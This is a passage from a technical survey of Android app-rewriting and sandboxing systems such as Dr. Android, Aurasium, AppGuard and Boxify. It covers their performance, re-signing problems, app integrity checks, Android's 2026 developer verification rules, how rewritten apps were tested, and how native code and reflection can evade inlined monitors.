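A ringtone change takes one short request to Mr. Hide, so 0.125 ms is probably close to the basic overhead of calling another process. Fetching a web page takes many requests, since the app has to look up the server, connect and then read the page piece by piece through Mr. Hide. A location update takes 440 ms, which is much longer than copying two coordinates would take. Mr. Hide polls the phone for its position, so most of the delay is probably spent waiting.

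The 2011 and 2012 papers report identical times, although the contacts filter changed between them. The contacts time is therefore probably for the older filter, which hid whole contacts.

Xu and colleagues also timed contact queries on a Nexus S, and Aurasium added about 0.35 ms to each. Mr. Hide added 3.2 ms, about nine times as much. Queries without a monitor took almost the same time in both tests (6.34 and 6.35 ms), but query time depends on how many contacts the phone holds and which fields the app requests, and neither group gave those details. The monitors also did different work, since Mr. Hide filtered the results in a separate process. The comparison supports the expectation that a separate process adds more time, but the factor of nine is only a rough guide.

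Jeon and colleagues did not measure speed in ordinary use, but informally they noticed no difference once an app had started. They suggested this was because interactive apps spend most of their time waiting for the user.

Jeon and colleagues did notice a delay at startup. An app has to connect to Mr. Hide before it can send any requests, but Android completes the connection only after the app's code has returned control to the system, so the code cannot pause to wait for it. They therefore made the app begin connecting as soon as it starts and show a splash screen with the words "Protected by Dr. Android and Mr. Hide". By the time the screen closes, the connection is ready, and hidelib opens the app's normal first screen.

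The most visible loss involved WebView, the Android component that displays web pages inside an app. Because hidelib had no replacement for it, rewritten apps showed placeholder text in place of the page. This affected screens in Google Sky Map and Shazam. It also removed advertisements from five other apps, including two Angry Birds games, because their advertising libraries used WebView. In all, half of the 14 test apps were affected, and the developer of a free app may depend on advertisements for income. Newer Android versions had added ways to intercept WebView's traffic, and Jeon and colleagues planned to use them.

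### AppGuard's objections to a separate monitor

One of Backes and colleagues' three objections to Mr. Hide was that the monitor may not be ready when the app first needs it. The splash screen solves this when the user taps the app's icon, but Android can also start an app in other ways, such as when another app opens one of its screens. Jeon and colleagues had not covered those cases by 2012. The app would then misbehave, but it could not complete the operation unchecked because it lacks the platform permission, which is the better way for a security tool to fail.

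Another objection concerned policies that depend on the app's internal state. AppGuard can read the app's objects directly, but a separate monitor has to receive copies of them, which makes the system slower and more complicated. This limits rules like AppGuard's check for weak passphrases in an encryption app, because choosing a passphrase involves no request to the system. It hardly matters for the permissions that Mr. Hide implements, because a connection request specifies the server and a contact query specifies the fields, so Mr. Hide already has the information it needs to decide.

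The strongest objection is that Mr. Hide needs every permission that its client apps have lost. An attacker who takes control of it, or finds a mistake in one of its checks, can use permissions that perhaps no single app held. AppGuard needs no special permissions, because each monitor uses only the permissions of the app it runs in.

Jeon and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They divided Mr. Hide into services that run in separate processes and use one Android permission each, which makes each service easier to audit. They also expected different organisations to offer such services and users to choose among them. But Android grants permissions to an app's user ID, so services packaged in the same app would still share its permissions. Separate processes protect against some errors, but dividing the permissions would require separate apps.

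AppGuard leaves the full permission with unvetted code, while Mr. Hide gathers permissions in a smaller program that users have to trust. Mr. Hide is safer when the app might be malicious, but AppGuard's monitor is probably enough for a well-meaning app that merely collects too much data. AppGuard also avoids creating a single program worth attacking.

### Boxify: running the app without changing it

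Two years after making these objections, the Saarland group itself adopted a separate monitor. In *Boxify*, Backes, Bugiel and colleagues (2015) argued that a monitor inside the app could suit "benign-but-buggy" programs, but an app determined to bypass it would succeed. They considered Mr. Hide an improvement that did not go far enough. A rewritten app without permissions can still use Binder and the file system, and earlier research had shown that even apps with no permissions could gain privileges and violate users' privacy.

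Boxify relies on the isolated process, a feature that Google added in Android 4.1. An app can ask Android to run one of its services in such a process, which gets a random user ID and almost no rights. Chrome uses it to contain bugs in the code that displays web pages. The isolated process is much more restricted than an app from which Dr. Android has removed some permissions:

| | App rewritten by Dr. Android | Code in an isolated process |
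|---|---|---|
| Android permissions | Any that Dr. Android left in the manifest | None |
| Files | Its own private files and public ones | Public files only |
| Other apps | Can start their screens and services where they allow it | Cannot start or query them |
| System services | All that need no missing permission | Only a few that a process needs to run |

An ordinary app would be useless under these conditions, so Boxify restores individual abilities under supervision. Boxify is itself a normal app that the user installs on an unmodified phone. Its main process, the Broker, holds the permissions and contains the policy checks. Each untrusted app runs in its own isolated process, called a Target. *NJAS* (Bianchi, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2015) also presents a sandbox for unmodified apps on ordinary phones.

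Boxify starts an app in the following way:

1. The Broker asks Android for a new isolated process.
2. Boxify's code in that process sets up two interceptors, one for Binder requests and one for system calls.
3. The Broker tells the process to load the untrusted app. It uses the same command that Android's own ActivityManager, the service that starts apps, would use.
4. To open the app's first screen, the Broker asks Android to open one of Boxify's own screens.
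5. When Android sends the signal to open it, the Broker replaces the name of Boxify's screen with the name of the app's screen and forwards the signal to the Target.

Android therefore identifies the running app as Boxify, and the app receives the same signals as if it were installed normally. Backes and colleagues compared this exchange of names to network address translation, which home routers use to let several computers share one Internet address.

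Apps find system services through a central directory called the ServiceManager. Boxify's Binder interceptor replaces the app's link to this directory with a link to the Broker, which can then return altered links to every service the app looks up. For system calls, Boxify overwrites function pointers much as Aurasium does. It intercepts only calls that would fail in an isolated process, such as opening a private file or creating a network socket.

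When the weather app asks for a socket, the Broker checks the policy, obtains the socket and gives the app a duplicate of its file handle. The app can then read and write without going through the Broker. Mr. Hide did not share the real handle, so every later use of the connection required another request.

In both Aurasium and Boxify, the interceptors run in the app's process, where a hostile app can remove them. Aurasium could then no longer enforce its policy. Boxify relies on the isolated process for security and uses the interceptors only to make the app work. Because that process has no rights to the network or the app's own files, an app that removed the interceptors would lose its only route to both.

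Boxify also reduced the risk that a new Android version would break the code for unpacking Binder's bytes, a weakness Backes and colleagues had criticised in Aurasium. Android's build tools generate this code from a description of each service, and the firmware includes it. Boxify uses the generated code and converts each request into a list of named values, so most of the Broker need not change between versions. The tools generated 4,242 of Boxify's 11,901 lines of Java. The prototype ran on Android 4.1 to 5.1.

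New policies were fairly short. The group used 351 lines of code to add controls from TISSA, an earlier modification of Android that lets users give each app real, filtered or false data. They used another 986 lines to separate work apps from private ones and give the work apps their own contacts and calendar.

### How well Boxify ran

Backes and colleagues timed Boxify on a Nexus 5 with Android 4.4.4:

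| Operation | Without Boxify | With Boxify | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening the camera | 103.24 ms | 104.48 ms | 1.24 ms |
| Querying contacts | 7.63 ms | 8.55 ms | 0.92 ms |
| Inserting a contact | 66.49 ms | 67.51 ms | 1.02 ms |
| Creating a socket | 120.83 ms | 121.58 ms | 0.75 ms |
| Opening a file | 0.0095 ms | 0.1227 ms | 0.1132 ms |
| Creating a directory | 0.0884 ms | 0.1994 ms | 0.1110 ms |

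Going through the Broker adds about 0.1 ms to a system call and about 1 ms to a request to an Android service, however long the operation itself takes. Opening a file therefore takes 13 times as long as before, while opening the camera takes barely 1% longer. Reading from an open file runs at full speed, so most apps should slow down only slightly. Four general benchmark apps scored less than 5% lower under Boxify. Boxify's 0.92 ms for a contact query is not comparable with Mr. Hide's 3.2 ms, because Boxify was measured on a Nexus 5, which is newer and faster than the Nexus S used for Mr. Hide.

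The group also ran 1,079 popular free apps in Boxify and sent each one 500 random taps and other events. Ninety-three apps (8.6%) crashed, mostly because they used rare system calls or Android functions that the Broker did not yet support. Backes and colleagues acknowledged that earlier rewriting systems had reported slightly fewer failures, but pointed out that an unsupported call in those systems would bypass the monitor unnoticed, whereas in Boxify it fails. Part of the higher crash rate therefore comes from failing safely, and can be fixed by adding the missing functions to the Broker.

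### What Boxify left open

Boxify fixed the main weakness of inlined monitors, because an app gains nothing by attacking code in its own process. It also left the app's package and signature untouched. But the isolated process can still make system calls directly to the Linux kernel. An app that exploits a kernel bug could gain full control of the phone, and Boxify offers no more protection against this than the earlier systems. Backes and colleagues hoped that later Android versions would let them block unneeded system calls, as Chrome already did on desktop Linux.

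An app can also detect that it is running inside Boxify, for example by checking its user ID, and then stop working or hide its bad behaviour. This gives it no extra rights, but the user may be tempted to install it normally. Apps inside Boxify are also not registered with Android, so they do not appear on the normal home screen or among the options for sharing a photo or a link.

Boxify's policies apply only to calls that reach the Broker. *Reference Hijacking* (You, Liang and colleagues, 2016) argues that this is not enough to repair a faulty system library or to track private data through it. Its method makes the app load an improved copy of the library, but this requires modifying the app's package, which Boxify avoids.

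Boxify's largest concession was the amount of trust it requires. The Broker needs every permission its apps might use, and since nobody can predict which apps the user will add, it usually holds all of them. The group had raised this objection against Mr. Hide in 2013. Backes and colleagues admitted that the Broker violates the principle of least privilege and is an attractive target. A broker that holds the credentials for all of an AI agent's tools has the same weakness. Backes and colleagues wanted the Broker to give up permissions it didn't need, but Android had no way for a running app to do that.

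The Broker also isolates apps from one another, which the kernel normally does. Boxify stores the private files of all its apps inside its own directory, and the Broker controls which app may open which file. It also checks permissions when one of these apps calls another. A mistake in the Broker could therefore expose a banking app's files to a game, which the kernel would have prevented had the user installed both apps normally.

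Von Styp-Rekowsky recalls that a major American technology company, which he does not name, negotiated with the group about Boxify in early 2016 despite these problems.

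## Repackaging and re-signing the app

Apart from sandboxes such as Boxify, the systems described so far all have to unpack a finished APK and build a new one that Android will install. Rebuilding is mostly routine, but signing causes more trouble because only the developer can produce the original signature, and other software may depend on it.

### Building the new package

Aurasium uses apktool, as Dr. Android does. Xu and colleagues describe a process with these steps:

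1. apktool unpacks the APK, decodes the manifest and resources, and disassembles classes.dex into smali, a readable text form of Dalvik bytecode.
2. Aurasium adds its own Java classes to the resulting folders, also as smali.
3. It copies in the native library that intercepts calls.
4. It declares its components in the manifest and arranges for Android to load the monitor first.
5. apktool assembles all the smali files into a new classes.dex and builds a new APK.
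6. Aurasium signs the APK.

The native library is easy to add because it is a separate file. The Java classes take more work because Android at that time required all of an app's bytecode to be in classes.dex. Aurasium converts all the bytecode to text, so it does not have to merge constant pools. Dr. Android does have to merge them, and needs a bytecode rewriter of about 10,000 lines to do so.

Aurasium took ten seconds on average to repackage an app, and the new APK was on average 52 KB larger.

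### Loading the monitor first

After adding the monitor's code to the package, the rewriter must also make Android run it. A desktop program usually starts at one fixed point, where a rewriter could insert a call to the monitor, but Android can start any of an app's public components first. If the monitor loaded only with the weather app's first screen, a system message could start the app's receiver before that screen opened, and the receiver's code would run unmonitored.

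Xu and colleagues solved this with the Application class. An app's manifest can name one class of this kind, and Android creates an object of that class whenever it is about to start the app, whichever component it needs. If the app has no such class, Aurasium names its own in the manifest. If the app already has one, Aurasium follows the chain of inheritance up to the class that directly extends Android's Application, and makes that class extend Aurasium's instead. With invented names, the change looks like this:

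```
before:  WeatherApp > BaseApp > android.app.Application
after:   WeatherApp > BaseApp > MonitorApp > android.app.Application
```

Each class here extends the one to its right. Java sets up a parent class before the classes that extend it, so the monitor is in place before any of the app's own code runs. The object Android creates is still a WeatherApp, so other app code that expects this class continues to work.

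Dr. Android adds its class at the other end of the inheritance chain. Jeon and colleagues made hidelib's class extend the app's own Application class, so Java sets up the app's class first, and some of the app's code could run before the connection to Mr. Hide exists. This order would leave a gap in enforcement in Aurasium, but under Dr. Android the app no longer holds the platform permission.

### What depended on the old signature

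An APK signed in the JAR format contains a list with a hash of each file. The developer signs this list with a private key, and the phone recalculates the hashes at installation. Any change to classes.dex or AndroidManifest.xml changes that file's hash. A rewriter can correct the list but cannot sign it as the developer, so it discards the old signature and signs with its own key.

Because the certificates no longer match, Android refuses to install the rewritten app over the original. The user has to uninstall the original first, which deletes its private data, and the developer's later updates will not install over the rewritten app. Some of the apps that Xu and colleagues rewrote could not be installed at all because they clashed with a version that came with the phone.

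Jeon and colleagues did not expect the new signature to cost developers advertising income. Each advertising library they had looked at uses an ID in the app's code to credit the developer, and Dr. Android does not change that ID.

The signature matters more when a developer's apps work together. Such apps can use signature permissions to open functions to each other, or they can share a user ID, which gives them access to each other's private files and permissions.

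### One new key for each developer key

Suppose a developer signs a weather app and a rain radar app with the same key. The radar app reads the user's saved places from the weather app through a function protected by a signature permission. If a rewriter signs each app with its own new key, the certificates no longer match and the radar app loses access.

Aurasium keeps one new key for each developer key, so apps that shared a signing key still share one after re-signing. When it first processes an app signed with a developer's key, D, it generates a new key, D′, and uses D′ again for every later app signed with D. Apps from another developer get a different key, so re-signing does not make unrelated apps appear to come from the same developer. Jeon and colleagues described the same scheme but did not implement it, because none of their test apps needed it.

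| Apps on the phone | Weather app's key | Radar app's key | Can the radar app read the saved places? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both originals | D | D | Yes |
| Both rewritten, with a fresh key for each app | K1 | K2 | No |
| Both rewritten, with one new key per developer | D′ | D′ | Yes |
| Only the weather app rewritten | D′ | D | No |

The scheme cannot help when the user rewrites only one of the two apps. If the apps also share a user ID, Android refuses to install the second one. Xu and colleagues did not consider this severe because they expected people to use Aurasium mostly on standalone apps from untrusted sources. Their reasoning is sensible for a game from an unknown website, but less convincing for a large company's family of apps, where the user would have to rewrite all of them or none, and some may be preinstalled.

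Before re-signing an app, Aurasium checks that the original signature is valid. Without this check, an attacker could copy the weather developer's certificate, which is public, into a malicious app and have Aurasium sign it with D′. Phones would then treat the malicious app and the rewritten weather app as coming from the same developer.

An attacker who stole the signing key D′ could sign a replacement for the rewritten weather app, and Android would accept it as an update and give it the app's stored data. The replacement could omit the monitor. A public rewriting service holds such a key for every developer whose apps it has processed, so a single break-in could affect all of them.

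Xu and colleagues therefore wanted to keep the keys apart from Aurasium's other services, preferably on a separate machine that only re-signs already signed apps. For more protection, they suggested hardware security modules, which use a key without revealing it. They also mentioned generating each new certificate from the original one with a master key. The service would then not have to store a collection of keys, but anyone who stole the master key could recreate them all.

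### Apps that check their own integrity

Some apps will not run after being modified. An app can get its own signing certificate from Android and compare it with the developer's, or it can calculate a hash of its APK file, which it may send to a server for checking. If the check fails, the app usually shows a warning and closes. Kim, Ha and colleagues (2017), in *Breaking Ad-hoc Runtime Integrity Protection Mechanisms in Android Financial Apps*, also found apps that opened Android's uninstaller to remove themselves.

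Kim and colleagues randomly picked 200 of the top 400 finance apps on Google Play in South Korea in January 2016. They found that 44 (22%) checked their own integrity and 73 checked whether the phone was rooted, so modifying Android would have risked breaking more of these apps than rewriting them would.

In *Context-driven systems for improved security and awareness on mobile platforms*, Zungur (2022) later tested repackaging alone, without adding a monitor. Zungur rebuilt 455 of the most popular finance apps on Google Play with apktool, signed them with new keys, and compared each rebuilt app's first screen with the original's on a real phone. The second and fourth rows below are calculated from the published counts.

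| Result | Apps |
|---|---|
| Rebuilt app ran and showed the same first screen | 211 |
| Rebuilt app ran but showed a different first screen | 83 |
| Rebuilt app did not run | 87 |
| apktool could not rebuild the app | 74 |

Of the 381 rebuilt apps, 170 (45%) either failed to run or looked different. Some of these may have had no integrity check, since apktool may have damaged them or their screens may have changed for other reasons, while an app that checks itself only at login would have passed. Zungur classed 12.96% of the 455 apps as detecting repackaging but none of the other conditions in the test, which included emulators and debuggers. Another 10.77% behaved normally only when unmodified and on a real phone.

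*ARAP* (Suo, Xue and colleagues, 2024), a much larger survey, examined 117,171 apps from 2016 to 2023 and reported signature checking in 97.3% of the benign apps from 2023. It counted any app that used version 2 or later of Android's signature scheme, whose signatures the phone itself checks at installation. An app can therefore be part of the 97.3% without containing any code that would stop a re-signed copy from running.

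Developers can also make self-checks harder to find. *ARMAND* (2020) describes a tool that adds many checks, called detection nodes, when the developer builds the app. If one of them detects a change, it makes the app fail, for example by throwing an exception. The checks are meant to stop people from distributing altered copies, but they cannot distinguish a pirate's changes from a privacy monitor that the user wanted. A rewritten app may start normally and crash later, when it reaches a check.

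All these checks are part of the app, so whoever rewrites the app can also change them. Kim and colleagues concluded that Android itself needed to provide integrity checks.

### Android's identity rules in late 2026

Android has since added several ways to establish where an app comes from, and their effects on a re-signed app differ widely.

The newer signature schemes change little for a rewriter. Version 2, introduced with Android 7.0, protects the APK as a whole rather than file by file, as the JAR format does. A rewriter still discards the old signature and adds a new one, but recent apps require the newer format. Version 3, introduced with Android 9, lets a developer move to a new key and keep the app's identity. This doesn't help a rewriter, because the developer has to authorise the move with the old key.

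Under Play App Signing, Google holds the key that signs the copies users receive, and the developer signs only the uploads to Google, usually with a different key. Google has required this for new apps on Play since August 2021. Even a developer who approves of the rewriting may therefore be unable to sign the rewritten app with the original key. Play also delivers many apps as a set of APKs, with separate files for languages or screen types. Android requires the same signature on all of them, so the rewriter has to re-sign the whole set.

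Play Integrity can make a re-signed app useless even if it installs and starts. The app requests a Google-signed verdict on itself and the phone. According to *I-HITL* (2026), one part of the verdict shows whether the app matches the version that Google Play distributed. The app forwards the verdict to its developer's server, which decides whether to provide the service. *Extending Layered Attestation into ARM Application Run-Times* (2026) describes a server that requires that Play recognize the app and that the app have the expected signing certificate.

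A re-signed app fails both tests. Further rewriting cannot help, because the rewriter does not control the server that makes the decision. A bank's server could refuse the login, while a weather app whose server never requests a verdict would work as before. Suo and colleagues found that 8.0% of benign apps from 2023 used Play Integrity or its predecessor, SafetyNet.

Developer verification affects installation. Android used to accept self-made certificates from anyone, but developers must now prove their identity to Google and register each app's package name, the unique name by which Android identifies it. Google's *Android developer verification* describes registration as a formal link between that name and the developer. Google enforces the rules on certified devices running Android 7 or later. Certified devices include most phones sold with Google's apps.

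Google's developer verification rules for Android took effect on September 30, 2026 in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand, as Keverenge (2026) reported in *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here*. Google limited the first phase to seven app stores, including its own and Samsung's, although Help Net Security's *Google sets timeline for Android developer verification enforcement* had described the rules as covering every installation on certified devices. A rewritten APK that a user installs from a file is therefore outside the first phase. According to Simons (2026), in *Android’s controversial sideloading rules go global in January*, Google will begin the worldwide rollout in January 2027 and extend the rules to all sources of apps over several months.

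A rewriting service could verify its own identity but would have difficulty registering the apps. A rewritten app normally keeps the original's package name, and the original is probably already registered, since registered apps account for over 99% of Android installations by Google's count. When a name is already in use, Google may reject another developer's key as not "eligible" and advise that developer to choose a different name. Google's guide for Play developers gives the example of a name that is installed on most phones with a different key.

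Changing the package name could break the app wherever its code, or a sibling app, refers to the old name. The service could instead request an exception for each app it rewrites, but every request requires an additional review by Google. This is hardly practical for a service that accepts any app a user sends.

Users will still be able to install unregistered apps by connecting the phone to a computer and using adb, Android's tool for developers, or by using what Google calls the advanced flow. According to Simons, the user starts the advanced flow by turning on a setting in the developer options, unlocking the phone again to confirm their identity, and confirming that nobody is pressuring them. They then restart the phone, wait 24 hours, and return to the setting to allow unregistered apps for seven days or indefinitely.

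Google designed the delay to hinder scammers, but it also applies to someone who wants to install a privacy monitor. A user who chooses the indefinite option has to wait only once. A public rewriting service would have to persuade new users to switch off a protection against malware before they could install their first rewritten app.

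## Testing whether the rewritten app still works

A rewritten app may install normally but crash when it opens, or run without working correctly. Most of the groups published success rates above 97%, but they measured success differently. Some counted the apps for which the rewriter could build a new package, some counted those that started, and some counted those that kept running under random input. An app can pass one of these tests and fail the next, and a weather app that passes all three may still show the wrong forecast.

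### Built, started and still running

ACVTool, a tool that records which of an app's instructions run during a test, illustrates how these rates differ. It unpacks, changes, rebuilds and re-signs apps in much the same way as Aurasium, but adds recording code instead of a monitor. In *Fine-grained Code Coverage Measurement in Automated Black-box Android Testing*, Pilgun, Gadyatskaya and colleagues (2018) began with 1,278 apps that ran normally on an emulator, a program that imitates a phone.

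1. They took each app apart and rebuilt it without adding anything. apktool failed to rebuild 23 apps, and another crashed when it started.
2. They added the recording code to the remaining 1,254 apps. This failed for three.
3. They started the other 1,251 and waited three seconds. Twelve crashed, which left 1,239.

In all, 39 apps failed, 24 of them before ACVTool had added any code. Without the plain rebuild in step 1, Pilgun and colleagues could have mistaken faults in the packaging tool for faults in their own code.

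The table shows what each group counted as success. The percentages are calculated from the published counts.

| Test | What counted as success | Apps that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Aurasium, store apps | New package built | 3,476 of 3,491 (99.6%) |
| Aurasium, malware | New package built | 1,258 of 1,260 (99.8%) |
| ACVTool | New package built | 1,251 of 1,278 (97.9%) |
| ACVTool | Ran for three seconds | 1,239 of 1,278 (96.9%) |
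| RetroSkeleton, network policy | New package built | 1,092 of 1,119 (97.6%) |
| RetroSkeleton, network policy | Started without crashing | 1,086 of 1,092 (99.5%) |
| RetroSkeleton, HTTPS policy | Started without crashing | 1,043 of 1,119 (93.2%) |
| AppGuard, 2013 version | No crash in 1,000 random events | 23,213 of 23,373 (99.3%) |

Aurasium's rates cover only repackaging. Xu, Saïdi and Anderson also ran 3,189 of the store apps on a phone (slightly more than the 3,031 for which they published permission counts) and used Monkey to send each one 500 random events. Aurasium reported at least one intercepted call from every app, which shows that the monitor had loaded but not that the app reached a usable screen.

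Davis and Chen chose 1,200 free apps at random and discarded those that did not install or launch before rewriting, which left 1,119. They rewrote each app four times, with a different policy each time. One policy restricted network access, another switched connections to HTTPS, a third displayed a count of background connections, and the fourth translated the app's text. Davis and Chen then started each rewritten app, read the logs and looked at a screenshot. They also confirmed that every app they counted as a success had run at least one of the added checks. Under every policy except the HTTPS one, over 99% of the rebuilt apps passed this launch test. For the network policy, they had failed to rebuild 27 apps, so 97.1% of the 1,119 passed both stages.

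AppGuard had the largest test, with 25,482 apps from Google Play and another store, SlideMe. Backes and colleagues first sent 1,000 random events to each original app. They set aside the 2,109 apps (8.3%) that crashed and repeated the test on rewritten copies of the rest. Of these copies, 160 (0.7%) crashed. The rate was 0.4% for apps from Google Play and 0.8% for apps from SlideMe.

Some of those 160 crashes may have had nothing to do with AppGuard. An app that crashes in one random run out of a hundred will probably pass the test in its original form and may then crash by chance after rewriting. A second run of the original apps would have shown how often this happens.

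Jeon and colleagues tested Dr. Android by hand on 14 apps. They tried every feature they could reasonably reach in the original, then checked that the same buttons and menus worked in the rewritten version. Almost every screen behaved as before, apart from the missing web content and a delay at startup. This check was much more thorough than waiting for a crash, but it cannot give a failure rate for apps in general because Jeon and colleagues chose apps that were easy to test by hand.

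Rewriting was much less reliable when it ran on early phones. Bartel, Allix and colleagues (2012), in *In-Vivo Bytecode Instrumentation for Improving Privacy on Android Smartphones in Uncertain Environments*, converted each app to Java bytecode, changed it and converted it back. Of 130 popular apps, 39 (30%) got through every step on one device and 33 (25%) on another. The devices were a phone and a tablet, but the paper's text and summary tables are inconsistent about which result came from which. The main obstacle was memory, because Android limited each program to 32 MB on the phone and 48 MB on the tablet, and the tool for the final conversion loaded every class at once. AppGuard also rewrote apps on the phone, but it avoided both conversions by editing Dalvik bytecode directly. Bartel and colleagues checked only one rewritten app for each of their two uses, removing advertisements and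 controlling permissions, to confirm that it still worked.

Success rates also go out of date. Samhi (2024), in *AndroLog*, tried ACVTool, which had gone four years without maintenance, on 2,000 apps from 2023. It processed only 966 of them (48%), compared with 97.9% in 2018. Part of the drop may come from the choice of apps, since Pilgun and colleagues had started with apps that already ran on their emulator. AndroLog, a newer tool for the same purpose, processed 1,957 of the 2,000 apps (98%), but Samhi did not test whether they ran afterwards.

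### Why rewritten apps failed

RetroSkeleton could not rebuild 27 of the 1,119 test apps, all of which contained native code. Its network policy adds a Java check to each native method so that the user can refuse the call, but in these apps an obfuscator, a tool that scrambles names to make code harder to read, had produced class names that the Java compiler would not accept. Only 49 of the test apps contained native code, so the policy failed on more than half of those 49. Davis and Chen could have left these methods unchecked, but they chose not to produce an app that was only partly monitored.

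The constructor problem described earlier caused 82% of the launch failures among apps rewritten by RetroSkeleton, and it affected fewer than 7% of the apps under any policy. Some of the other failures came from the design of a policy. For instance, the translation policy started a new background thread for every piece of text, so an app that filled many labels at once could reach Android's thread limit.

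Most apps that crashed under AppGuard mishandled the error they received when AppGuard refused a call. Backes and colleagues called this bad coding style and wrote that popular apps do not have the problem. A refused connection looks like a lost signal, so such an app might also crash when its user enters a tunnel. Other apps closed because they detected the new signature. In rare cases, a mock value broke an assumption in the app's code. For example, an app might expect every contact list to have at least one entry.

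A policy can be too narrow even when the rewriting is correct. RefineDroid, the tool that suggests permissions for Dr. Android, missed one Internet domain in each of three test apps, so a user who granted only the suggested domains could lose a feature.

Davis and Chen asked whether blocking network access for an app that needs it should count as "breaking" the app. If the user wanted to cut off an advertising server, a missing advertisement is the intended result. A crash is a fault under any policy, but the tester can't judge a missing feature without knowing what the user meant to block.

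### What random input misses

Monkey taps the screen at random, so it rarely gets past a login screen and won't complete a payment that needs a card number. The groups that used it also looked mainly for crashes. Backes and colleagues acknowledged that they did not check whether the rewritten app does the same thing as the original (semantic equivalence), so a messaging app that always showed an empty contact list would have passed.

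Even long random tests reach only part of an app. In *Improving Random Testing via LLM-powered UI Tarpit Escaping for Mobile Apps*, Xu, Su and colleagues (2026) ran Monkey on 12 popular apps for three hours each. On average, it executed 29.9% of the lines of code and opened 36.3% of the screens. In a separate test, random testing spent about half its time stuck among similar screens. AppGuard's test was probably much shorter, since its 1,000 events would take about 50 seconds at one event every 50 milliseconds, the pace Pilgun and colleagues used in a similar test.

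Random input can get stuck on a page of the podcast app AntennaPod where 68 of the 70 possible actions leave the user on the same page. The chance that eight random actions in a row all stay there is (68/70)⁸, or 79%. AntennaPod also crashed if the user subscribed to a podcast on that page and then immediately went back. The next page has 80 possible actions, so a random tester would pick this pair once in 5,600 attempts, or 0.018% of the time (the paper gives 0.18%).

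Large apps are harder still. In WeChat, an improved version of Monkey that aims at real buttons opened only 116 of 1,988 screens.

Testing by hand reaches more of an app but still misses some functions. Jeon and colleagues put items in a shopping cart but did not buy them, because that would have cost money. During the test, the Amazon app contacted only two of the nine Internet domains that RefineDroid had found in it. Amazon uses different domains for different countries, so a tester in one country would not see most of them.

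### Fifty rewritten apps on one phone

A failure rate of 0.7% seems negligible for a single app, but a user who wants protection would rewrite many. Suppose a phone has 50 rewritten apps, each with AppGuard's measured chance of crashing, and that the failures are independent. The probability that at least one app crashes is:

```
1 − (1 − 160/23,373)^50 = 0.29
```

So about 29% of such users would have at least one app that ran before and now crashes. The figure would be 20% with the Google Play rate, 34% with the SlideMe rate, and 97% with the 6.8% failure rate of RetroSkeleton's HTTPS policy.

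Failures are probably not fully independent, because apps from one developer may share faulty code or a signature check, and some users install several of them. Fewer than 29% of users would then be affected, but some would lose several apps at once. The average would still be about one broken app for every three phones. The true number of faults is probably higher, though, because months of daily use run far more code than 1,000 random taps.

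### What a sounder test would compare

A better test would extend the plain rebuild that Pilgun and colleagues used. The tester would prepare several copies of each app and perform the same actions in all of them:

| Copy of the app | Likely source of a difference that first appears here |
|---|---|
| Original, run twice | Normal variation, such as new advertisements or news |
| Rebuilt and re-signed, with no added code | The packaging tool, or a check of the app's own signature |
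| Rewritten, with all policies switched off | The monitor's code |
| Rewritten, with the policies switched on | Refused calls and mock values |

Pilgun and colleagues did part of this for 50 apps, sending the original and rewritten versions of each app the same sequence of 250 random events. They saw no unexpected crashes and little difference in running time. But even with no unexpected crashes in 50 apps, the true failure rate could be as high as about 6%, at the 95% confidence level.

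The tester should compare what the original and rewritten apps display, save and send to their servers, as well as whether they crash. Test accounts and test payment cards would let the tester check logins and purchases. Recording each action by the button it uses, instead of its position on the screen, would also help. For example, RetroSkeleton's network policy can open a dialog that the original app does not have, and a tap recorded by position would then land on the dialog instead of the app.

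Finally, the tester has to attempt something the policy forbids, such as connecting the weather app to a server that is not on its list. If the monitor had failed to load, the rewritten app would behave like the original and pass every other comparison.

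## Judging what the monitor cannot see: native code, reflection and lower layers

Testing a forbidden connection shows that the monitor stops an app that connects in the usual way, but a developer who wants to avoid the monitor may connect another way. Xu and colleagues conceded that no strong barrier separates Aurasium from the app it watches, and Backes and colleagues expected a determined attacker to get past AppGuard.

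### One process, one set of rights

Android sandboxes each app as a whole. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Android Security Overview*, bytecode and native code run in the same security environment within that sandbox. Android therefore puts no boundary between an app's own code and a monitor that a rewriter has added to it. Both share the same user ID, permissions and memory.

For bytecode, the Dalvik virtual machine partly substitutes for this boundary. Bytecode can use objects only through the fields and methods that their classes define, so it cannot access the function pointers that Aurasium changes or the method records that AppGuard changes.

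Native code can alter the monitor's code and data, and even the virtual machine. *Going Native*, a 2016 study of native code in Android apps by Afonso, Bianchi and colleagues, points out that marking this memory as read-only does not help, because a process can change the protection of its own memory. Native code can also call the kernel directly, bypassing the C library functions that Aurasium monitors. The kernel then checks only whether the app holds the required permission, and apps rewritten by Aurasium or AppGuard keep their permissions.

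Complete mediation therefore fails once hostile native code is running. Erlingsson and Schneider had rewritten machine code, but the Android systems left the instructions in an app's native libraries unchanged.

### Reflection and code loaded later

A rewriter that searches the bytecode for calls to openConnection() can miss a call made by reflection, because the app may build the method's name only at run time. A hostile app could also use reflection to access the monitor's Java objects and change its decisions.

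Aurasium and the 2013 version of AppGuard can usually check calls hidden by reflection, because those calls still reach the C function (Aurasium) or Dalvik method record (AppGuard) where the check runs. A system that changes the app's call instructions has to handle reflective calls separately, which Backes and colleagues say I-ARM-Droid does.

Both groups restrict reflection to protect the monitor's objects. Aurasium blocks reflective access to its own classes. It also checks the call stack when something tries to open the file that stores the user's earlier decisions, and allows the request only if it came from Aurasium's code.

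AppGuard's ReflectionPolicy watches calls to methods such as Class.forName() and Class.getField() and blocks access to the monitor's package. The developer compiled the app before the monitor was added, so the app's bytecode has no ordinary references to the monitor's classes and would need reflection to find them. AppGuard also holds data that must stay secret, including the pointers to the original methods and the real phone numbers behind its mock references.

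The first AppGuard missed bytecode that an app downloads after installation. Such bytecode was less of a problem for Aurasium and the later AppGuard because it still reaches the functions they intercept. If the bytecode needs a native library, Aurasium detects the attempt to load that library.

### Calls below the watched methods

The "complete mediation of security-relevant methods" promised in the 2013 report on AppGuard covers only the methods on AppGuard's list. Backes and colleagues acknowledged that an app could include its own version of part of Android's library and call the layers underneath. They said every inlined monitor that watches method calls has this weakness. Aurasium, which watches the C library, is less exposed.

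Hao, Singh and Du (2013) examined access control by bytecode rewriting, found that its coverage was incomplete, and proposed repairs.

### Why both systems warn the user

Every Android app in this period had to start as Java code, so even malware had to load its first native library through a fixed route. Aurasium is already running at that point and always detects the attempt. It then has to decide whether to let the library load.

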